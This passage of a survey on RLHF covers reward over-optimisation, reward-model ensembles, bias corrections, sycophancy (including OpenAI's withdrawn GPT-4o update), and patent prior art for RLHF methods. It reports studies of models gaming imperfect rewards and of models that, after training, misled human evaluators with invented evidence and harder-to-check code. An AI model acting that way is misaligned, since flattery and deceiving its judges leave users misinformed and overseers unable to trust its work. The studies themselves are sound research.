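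With light-tailed errors, extreme scores are too improbable for this to work. If the response overrated by 1,000 points had a probability of e^(−1000), writing it 1% of the time would add about 9.9 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the true quality of the best policy rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

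They tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. The highest-scoring text their search found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. This makes the catastrophic case unlikely for those models, and a developer can rule it out by capping the reward. Ordinary over-optimisation can still happen, because real errors are probably related to quality. The falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues found are evidence that independent noise is not the whole problem.

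### Combining several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that exploits an error in one is less likely to score well with all of them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores cautiously, taking either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty based on the variance. If four models give a response 1 point and the fifth gives it 3, the average is 1.4 but the lowest score is 1. With a penalty of half the variance, the combined score is 1.08.

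Coste and colleagues used a gold model as Gao and colleagues had, but flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Either cautious method prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n up to 12,500 responses, while a plain average did not. With PPO, the cautious methods also needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation took a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was much worse.

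Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. Their ensembles beat single reward models, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs, which are expensive. But all the members shared some errors. Policies trained for summary quality still became too wordy, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that adding members averages out independent errors, but the policy still converges on any bias the members share.

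The members of an ensemble also need a common scale, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of each member's scores. If one member's scores for a prompt were all lower than the others', taking the lowest score would always select that member. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps each pair's scores centred near zero.

### Correcting one bias at a time

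Developers can also remove a known bias directly, for instance by subtracting points for length. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, the reward did not rise during training on two of their three datasets. On the third, responses became shorter but won only 44% of comparisons with responses from ordinary PPO. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the reward model's preference for length. It also cut the model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests the model had learned little else.

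Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each answer. They averaged these lists separately for wordy and concise correct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. Removing the component along that direction before computing the score reduced the length bias without noticeably harming accuracy. The same method worked for the bias against uncertainty but not for sycophancy, which doesn't seem to correspond to one simple direction.

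Even when a correction works, the model can exploit a different error in the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by GRPO with different length penalties. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without a length penalty, the same training changed neither figure. Penalising length probably discouraged hedging, which adds words and which reward models already score lower.

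Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only accuracy and length would have concluded that the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show which had happened. They recommend optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, by best-of-n or a short training run, and measuring changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.

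### Fresh comparisons

New comparisons of the current policy's responses show the reward model the very text that it has been overrating. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own formula. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gain is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

With the earlier values of β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, a second round adds about 1.2 points, but adding another 1.2 takes two more rounds. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. It must fail when the rounds are very short. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

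Real human judgements support this remedy. When Anthropic compared policies trained on equal-sized datasets, crowdworkers preferred the one trained partly on newer data. Yet even the refreshed reward models did not correctly predict how crowdworkers would rate the final policies. Bai and colleagues attributed a significant part of the mismatch to further changes in the policy's responses since the last comparisons. Refreshing the data also does not correct mistakes that labellers keep making.

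## Faults that come from the human judgements

A reward model that predicted every human choice correctly would still train a flawed policy, because the choices have faults. People like to be agreed with, and they approve work whose errors they can't see. Different people also want different things, which no single score can express.

### Sycophancy in preference data

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

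To test whether labellers reward this behaviour, the team took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a labeller would prefer a response. It predicted held-out choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors, but no feature shifted the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and labellers also favoured truthful responses.

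Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also did worse as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs, so their errors came more from not knowing the facts than from wanting to be agreed with. The test was severe because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

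Agreeing with a user is not a fault when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether each user's claim was valid before counting agreement as sycophancy. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 points in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreeing with valid claims. But when users made mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

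### How training amplifies a small preference

A slight preference for agreement in the data can still have a large effect on the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the probability that the reference model agrees with it. For the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward, the change in that probability is

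p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(score/KL coefficient) over agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over corrections, and Z = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀.

Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, agreeing responses score 1, corrections score 0.5, and the KL coefficient is 0.5. Then m₁ is 7.39, m₀ is 2.72, and the policy agrees 40% of the time. If the reference model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same rewards would raise the rate of agreement to just 2.7%. A model that almost always corrects a factual error before reinforcement learning is therefore fairly safe from this effect.

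Training can make agreement more common even when agreeing responses have a lower average score than corrections. Suppose corrections score 0.5, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and 10% score 3, for an average of 0.3. With a KL coefficient of 10, agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.8%. With a coefficient of 0.5, it rises from 20% to 79%, because the policy concentrates on the rare flattering answers that score 3.

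Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. In the first example the penalty is 0.5, the gap between the two scores. They prove that, among policies that do not increase sycophancy, the resulting policy is the closest to ordinary RLHF in KL divergence. Using the penalty well requires a way to tell false beliefs from true ones, since penalising all agreement would also discourage the model from confirming correct answers.

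### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory. Another added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable responses. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

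Experiments with users make it plausible that models learn sycophancy from human judgements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that participants in earlier studies rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to return to the models that gave them. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed that model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

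The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called the release a wrong decision. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials go well.

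### What newer models show

Both cases suggest that preference training causes sycophancy, but newer open models allow a more direct test because their developers release a copy of the model from each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three such models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when challenged. The Perez test measures how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated. ELEPHANT covers social behaviour, such as validating users or accepting their assumptions when they ask for advice. The figures are percentages, and higher figures mean more sycophancy.

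| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
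| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the sycophancy was already there before preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for Olmo 3 on the Perez test, came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

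Human preferences may still contribute to sycophancy. Developers often use other models' responses as demonstrations, as Olmo 3's did, and those models may have become sycophantic through their own preference training. The three models were also trained with DPO or a close variant, so the results don't show what longer optimisation against a reward model would do. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that sycophancy was present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began. They added that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it during training, but it was not removed.

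Replacing human labellers with a language model does not remove the problem of inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than when the instructions played down those values. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

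### Work that people cannot judge well

Some errors are hard to see even for a careful judge who doesn't want flattery. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such errors harder to catch. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests.

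The researchers trained the question-answering model by PPO with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments on this task, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, which resembled how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The false approval rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

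| Set-up | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless.

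Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in the experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to 482. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right.

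They repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the missing-text problem but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also lack time to check long texts.

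Nobody has repeated the human part of the study or re-run the programming task, where the code cut short roughly a third of the problems. The evidence now supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title, namely that training can teach a model to persuade people of wrong answers when neither the reward nor the policy has access to the facts. The repaired experiment suggests that a model may instead learn to give correct answers when the facts are available and it can use them.

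### Helping people judge

People can misjudge a model's output even when they have access to the facts. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Researchers have therefore tried to make judging easier.

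A language model can help a person judge a response by criticising it first, or two models can debate the answer. Wen and colleagues note that most work on such aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Critics can also make mistakes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes gave flawed critiques for correct verdicts. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who relies on an AI critic needs some other way to establish that the critic is trustworthy.

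Showing evidence beside an answer has been tested more thoroughly. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind assistant that could search the web and display an excerpt with its answer. Raters found 78% of its answers with evidence both plausible and supported by the excerpt, compared with 61% for an untrained version that always searched. But an answer supported by its excerpt can still be false if the page is unreliable. In a small check of ordinary conversations, the researchers rated 63% of Sparrow's answers fully true, compared with 44% for a version without search. Evidence also made some failures worse, because Sparrow could often find convincing pages to support medical advice or stereotypes that its rules forbade.

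Sparrow's excerpts came from a search engine, but the policies in Wen and colleagues' experiment could write their own quotations, and invented evidence was one of the things that misled the evaluators.

Glaese and colleagues also divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not making threats and not giving financial advice, and asked raters about one rule at a time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between raters was 0.53 when they were asked about specific harms and 0.37 when asked whether the same conversations were harmful in general. A model trained on the rule-by-rule judgements detected violations better than one trained on a single safe-or-unsafe label. Raters who tried to make the trained Sparrow break a given rule succeeded 8% of the time.

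Rules cover only what someone thought to write down. When raters looked for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained kinds of harm that no specific rule covered. Rules also apply to one conversation at a time, so they don't catch patterns across many. Sparrow could follow its rule against stereotypes in each answer while favouring stereotyped answers overall, and reinforcement learning increased this bias.

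### When people disagree

None of these aids helps when people judge carefully and still want different things. Suppose someone plans to quit a job and write a novel, and three labellers compare a blunt reply, an encouraging one and a neutral one.

| Labeller | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Blunt | Encouraging | Neutral |
| Ben | Encouraging | Neutral | Blunt |
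| Chloe | Neutral | Blunt | Encouraging |

The majority preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier example with responses A, B and C. Blunt beats encouraging, encouraging beats neutral and neutral beats blunt, each by two to one. No set of scores can match all three preferences, so training on equal numbers of each comparison produces equal scores.

With uneven data, the result depends on which pairs people happened to judge. If the labellers compared only blunt with encouraging and encouraging with neutral, each gap in score would be ln 2, or 0.69. The reward model would put blunt 1.39 points above neutral and predict that 80% of people prefer it, though only a third do. The policy would learn to be blunt, but if the labellers had skipped a different pair, it would have learned to be encouraging or neutral.

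The choice of labellers also matters. Casper and colleagues report that about half of OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were aged 25 to 34. Anthropic's labellers were 68% white. Other researchers found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. The cause is unclear, but OpenAI had selected labellers partly because they agreed with its researchers. Standard training also treats disagreement between labellers as noise, so the model usually learns the majority's view.

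Pluralistic methods try to preserve the disagreement. The annotators for the Community Alignment dataset came from several countries. The dataset shows a much weaker preference for agreeable responses than the other datasets do, which suggests that the choice of people and instructions changes what a model learns, though its prompts and responses also differed. The diffusion reward model that Wang, He and colleagues proposed in 2026 predicts a spread of scores instead of one. A third approach trains a policy to win comparisons against other policies. In the example, the policy would settle on giving each reply a third of the time, which treats the labellers equally but gives each of them their favourite reply only that often.

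Personalised methods give each user a separate reward, often by learning how much weight that person places on a few shared qualities. Ana, Ben and Chloe could then each get their first choice. The training data must record who made each comparison. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that a mixture of several people's rewards cannot be recovered from anonymous choices alone. Personalisation can't settle questions that need the same answer for everyone, such as whether the model should help with a request that could harm someone else.

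Personalisation can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages designed to invite agreement, with and without a profile of the user placed just before the message. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Agreement also rose when the models received a conversation with a different person, so they were not simply adopting the views in a matching profile. Long analytical text lowered agreement slightly. The experiment only added information to the prompt, and training a personalised reward might have a larger or smaller effect. Even so, OpenAI's responses to the GPT-4o failure included more personalisation.

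### Fixable problems and fundamental limits

Casper and colleagues divided RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better practice could solve, and fundamental ones, which would require a different method. They described the boundary as soft. Later work supports much of this division, though for partly different reasons.

| Problem | Classification in 2023 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers have biases, which models may pander to | Tractable | Bhattacharjee and colleagues found large differences between datasets, so careful collection can help. Yang and colleagues found that much sycophancy comes from earlier stages. |
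| People judge difficult work badly | Fundamental | Wen and colleagues found that evaluators working under time limits misjudged 31% to 43% of responses even before PPO training. |
| Models can mislead their judges | Fundamental | Wen and colleagues observed this, but in one setting it disappeared after others repaired the experiment. |
| One reward cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | Preference cycles make this a mathematical limit. Methods that avoid it give up the single score. |
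| Responses become less varied | Tractable | In Olmo 3, imitation caused most of the loss, so changing the reinforcement learning alone would not fix it. |

Whether a limit is fundamental depends partly on how RLHF is defined. A system that uses AI critics, written rules and separate rewards for different users still learns from human judgements, but it no longer fits the simple three-stage procedure. People also have difficulty judging hard tasks, but calling this limit fundamental is less useful in mathematics and programming, where developers can often replace the human judge with an automatic check. The limit matters most for advice, research and policy questions, where no such check exists.

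Casper and colleagues conclude that RLHF is useful as one layer of protection among several, provided the other layers fail in different ways. They suggest adding adversarial testing, outside audits and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. The case for keeping RLHF is strongest where a measure other than human approval confirms the improvement. For example, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers more often than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, as scored by an automatic grader.

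A more pessimistic view is that RLHF mainly hides faults, because it removes only the errors that people notice. Wen and colleagues warn that developers may then believe a model has improved when it has only become more convincing. Other checks can miss the same faults. They tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify flawed programs. It had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did little better than chance on their own RLHF-trained model. The flaws in their training set-up make it hard to know how common such hidden errors are in practice.

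The GPT-4o case partly supports both views. User approval hid the fault during training and testing, but OpenAI's main reward signal had previously kept sycophancy under control, and a few testers noticed something was wrong before the release.

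## Earlier publications as prior art against a patent

Researchers have published nearly every step of RLHF described so far, and each publication limits what anyone can patent afterwards. A patent covers only what is new, and prior art is everything that was public on the relevant date. How much a paper blocks depends on its date, the wording of the patent claim and, if the inventors published the paper themselves, the country where they seek the patent.

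### Claims and dates

A patent ends with numbered sentences called claims, which define what others may not do without the owner's permission. The much longer description explains the invention but does not itself restrict what others may do. According to *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), a post on the patent-law blog IPKat, a product or method infringes a claim only if it has every feature in that claim. Adding a feature therefore narrows a claim but also makes it harder for prior art to defeat.

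Examiners compare a claim with what was public before its priority date, which US law calls the effective filing date. This is the date of the application itself or of an earlier application that supported the claim. *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)*, from the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, explains that claims in one application can have different dates. Suppose an inventor files a description of a reward model in January and an expanded version in October that adds document retrieval. A claim to the reward model alone can keep the January date, while a claim that includes retrieval gets the October date. A paper published in June would count only against the retrieval claim.

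### Novelty and obviousness

Under section 102 of title 35 of the U.S. Code (2018), an inventor can't patent something that was already patented, described in a printed publication, in public use, on sale or otherwise available to the public. A document defeats a claim for lack of novelty only if it discloses every element, arranged as in the claim, and tells a skilled reader enough to make the invention without undue experimentation. It need not show that the invention works well.

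A single earlier example is enough to defeat a broad claim. If a paper describes training with PPO, a later claim to the same steps with "reinforcement learning" in place of PPO is not new. But a claim to PPO may still be new if the older paper mentions only reinforcement learning in general.

Patent applications can also be prior art, so an applicant can search every paper and still miss some. In the United States, another inventor's earlier application counts from its filing date once it becomes public, which usually takes 18 months.

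Even a new invention cannot be patented under Section 103 if its differences from the prior art would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. An examiner may combine several documents to show this. The USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* rest on two Supreme Court decisions. Under *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), examiners must establish what the prior art contained, how the claim differs from it and how skilled an ordinary practitioner was. They also weigh evidence such as unexpected results or other people's failed attempts. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Court held that a combination of familiar elements is likely to be obvious if it only produces predictable results.

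The USPTO's *Examples of Basic Requirements of a Prima Facie Case of Obviousness* includes two Supreme Court cases about inventions that combined known parts. In one, an inventor had mounted a known type of heater on a known type of paving machine, and the Court found this obvious because each part did what it would have done separately. In the other, the Court upheld a patent on a battery built from two known electrodes because earlier work had suggested such a battery would be impractical.

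The manual also describes a dispute over the stomach drug omeprazole. The inventors had put an extra layer between the drug and its coating. Such layers were well known, but nobody had recognised that the coating was damaging the drug, so a skilled person had no reason to add one. The courts held that the claim was not obvious.

### When inventors publish first

US law gives inventors a one-year grace period after they publish an invention. If they file within that year, their own publication does not count as prior art against their patent. The exception also covers publications by anyone who got the material from them. It covers another group's independent publication of the same material only if the inventors published first.

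Long author lists complicate this in machine learning, where a paper may credit dozens of people for data collection and engineering. According to the USPTO's *Grace Period Inventor-Originated Disclosure Exception*, an examiner treats a paper as prior art if it has more authors than the application has inventors, unless evidence shows that the inventors were the source. Under another part of the USPTO's manual, an inventor can supply that evidence by stating unequivocally that the named inventors came up with the material and giving a reasonable explanation of what the other authors did.

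Europe has no general grace period. Under the convention text in *Article 54 Novelty*, from the European Patent Office (EPO), everything made public in any way before the filing date counts as prior art, including the inventors' own work. The EPO's *Article 55 Non-prejudicial disclosures* makes exceptions only for an evident abuse against the applicant, such as a leak in breach of confidence, and for display at certain official international exhibitions. Both exceptions cover only the six months before filing. The EPO's *State of the art* adds that this period runs back from the actual European filing date, even if the applicant has an earlier priority date from another country.

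Suppose a team posts a paper on 1 March 2027 and files its first patent application on 1 February 2028. The paper counts as prior art against the application in Europe but not in the United States. To remain eligible for a patent in both places, the team has to file before it posts the paper.

### When a paper or blog post counts

The USPTO's *“Printed Publications” as Prior Art* counts websites, forum posts and videos as printed publications if interested people with ordinary skill could have found them with reasonable diligence. The examiner doesn't have to prove that anyone read the document. A document counts from the day it is posted, so a paper on arXiv, the website where most machine-learning researchers post their work, counts before any journal or conference accepts it. Material added in a later revision counts only from the date of that revision.

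The EPO's *Other "print equivalent" publications* mentions arXiv when discussing sources with generally reliable dates. Blog posts can be harder to date because their owners can edit them without leaving a record. Under the EPO's *Establishing the publication date*, examiners check whether a date is correct and then whether the content was public on that date. US examiners can use the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and accept its time stamp unless the applicant successfully challenges it. An undated page cannot serve as prior art without evidence of when it went up, though it may still help show what people in the field knew.

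In the United States, a document can be online and still not count as a printed publication. In one case, a university library's website listed a technical report only by author and year, and its keyword search was unreliable. A court agreed that the report did not qualify, because a researcher might have had to skim hundreds of unrelated titles to find it. The European test is easier to meet, because the theoretical possibility of access is enough, according to the EPO's *Availability to the public*.

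### What researchers had published by early 2022

Programs learned rewards from people before modern language models existed. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone published in 2008, a person watched a program play Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the moves with the highest predicted approval. People could train a reasonable player within a few games. The paper therefore disclosed a learned model of human judgement, but the model was trained on ratings of behaviour instead of comparisons.

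Methods that learn from comparisons soon followed. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag described a method in which an expert ranks a robot's behaviours and the program learns to estimate the value of new ones. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli proposed learning from choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also traces reward modelling to work outside robotics on ranking search results, some of it using users' clicks to learn.

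Christiano, Leike and colleagues combined comparisons with neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, posted in June 2017. People compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a video game. A reward model learned from their choices through a version of the Bradley–Terry model. Reinforcement learning trained the policy while people continued to make new comparisons. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The paper did not use PPO, which appeared the following month, and did not involve language. A 2018 follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations, again in video games.

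In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model. Labellers chose the best of four continuations of a passage. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the policy using PPO with a KL penalty, which came from 2017 work by Jaques and colleagues. For writing in a positive or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the trained model to the original 86% of the time. The results for summarising were less impressive, as the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source even after 60,000 comparisons.

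A paper's technical details are prior art, as well as its main result. Ziegler and colleagues gave a formula for adjusting the KL coefficient automatically, by up to 2% at a time. They also described retraining the reward model 19 times during a run as new comparisons came in, and released some of their code. Anyone who now claims an automatically adjusted KL penalty or a regularly refreshed reward model has to show how it differs from these earlier methods.

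In September 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* described the full procedure, from demonstrations to PPO with a KL penalty, in one document. OpenAI's researchers used people's own summaries of their Reddit posts as demonstrations, collected about 65,000 comparisons, and noted that developers could repeat the steps. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

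OpenAI published its InstructGPT blog post on 27 January 2022 and the full paper on 4 March. Both extended the procedure from writing summaries to following customers' instructions in general, and the paper added details such as the pretraining mix.

### A claim chart

A claim chart compares each element of a claim with the documents that might disclose it. Suppose that on 1 June 2022 an applicant with no connection to any of these researchers files the following invented claim: a method of training a language model by

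- fine-tuning it on demonstrations;
- collecting comparisons of its responses;
- training a reward model on the comparisons;
- optimising the language model by PPO with a KL penalty;
- having the reward model consult retrieved documents when it scores a response.

| Work | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | Reward model consults documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
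| TAMER (2008) | No | No | Yes, but trained on ratings | No | No |
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| WebGPT (December 2021) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on interpretation |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

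The 2019 entry is arguable because the model for the style tasks was trained on books before reinforcement learning. The model learns how to write from the books, but nobody wrote them as example responses.

If the claim had only the first four elements, the 2020 paper alone would defeat it for lack of novelty. Neither that paper nor InstructGPT discloses all five. Combining one of them with a document about retrieval would not defeat novelty either, because a single document must disclose every element.

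WebGPT is a harder case. OpenAI trained this version of GPT-3 to search the web before answering, and its reward model scored each answer together with the excerpts the policy had collected. US examiners give a claim its broadest reasonable interpretation consistent with the description, so they might well decide that this reward model does "consult retrieved documents". If so, WebGPT would disclose all five elements, and the claim would not be new.

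The applicant could respond by narrowing the claim to a reward model that runs its own search, separate from the policy's. The narrower claim would probably be new compared with WebGPT, but it would be less valuable, because a competitor whose reward model reads only the policy's excerpts would not infringe it.

The examiner would then consider obviousness. Automated web search was well known, and WebGPT had already shown a reward model using text from the web. The WebGPT paper also gave a reason to make the change. It warned that a model might pick sources that people find convincing but that do not fairly represent the evidence, and an independent search is a natural way to check for this. The applicant could not easily rely on the omeprazole argument, since researchers had already recognised the problem.

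The applicant's best response would be evidence that the result was unpredictable. For example, if independent search unexpectedly stopped over-optimisation, the combination would have done more than add a fact check to a known procedure. Earlier experiments suggesting that search makes reward models worse would also help, as similar evidence did for the battery. Showing only that the reward model caught more factual errors would be much weaker, because a skilled person would expect that.

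If the WebGPT researchers had filed the claim themselves, the US grace period could exclude their paper from the prior art, because it was less than six months old on 1 June 2022. The paper would still count in Europe, and the 2020 paper would count in both places.

### OpenAI's text-editing patent

One example is OpenAI's US patent 11,983,488, *Systems and methods for language model-based text editing*, which has 16 claims. Claim 10 covers a method that starts with an empty text prompt and a user's instructions. A language model writes some text, the user gives new instructions, and the method replaces at least part of the text. The method also includes "aligning" the language model through repeated cycles of machine learning that use a measure of the results and some form of labelled or demonstration data.

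The claim therefore does not cover RLHF alone. A developer who trains a model by RLHF without the editing steps does not perform the whole method.

OpenAI filed the application on 14 March 2023, and the patent lists no earlier application, so on the record that is its priority date. A reader's comment under IPKat's post gives 13 March instead, but the one-day difference doesn't affect any of the works discussed here. The grace period starts in March 2022. Both InstructGPT publications came out before then, the paper by about ten days, so they count as prior art even though they are OpenAI's own.

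The description overlaps with RLHF in several places. It refers to demonstrations of desired behaviour and to a component that receives comparison data and ranks the model's outputs. It lists PPO among many possible models, and claim 8 adds reinforcement learning to a related system. The tasks listed in the description, such as brainstorming, rewriting and closed question answering, are the same ten categories that the InstructGPT paper used to sort customers' prompts. But the passages on ranking and optimisation do not describe training a reward model on comparisons and then using its scores as the reward.

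This table compares the parts of claim 10 with the earlier papers.

| Part of claim 10 | What the RLHF papers disclose |
|---|---|
| An empty text prompt with separate user instructions | InstructGPT responds to instructions, but whether its input matches this wording is open to argument |
| Setting model parameters from the instructions | No clearly matching step |
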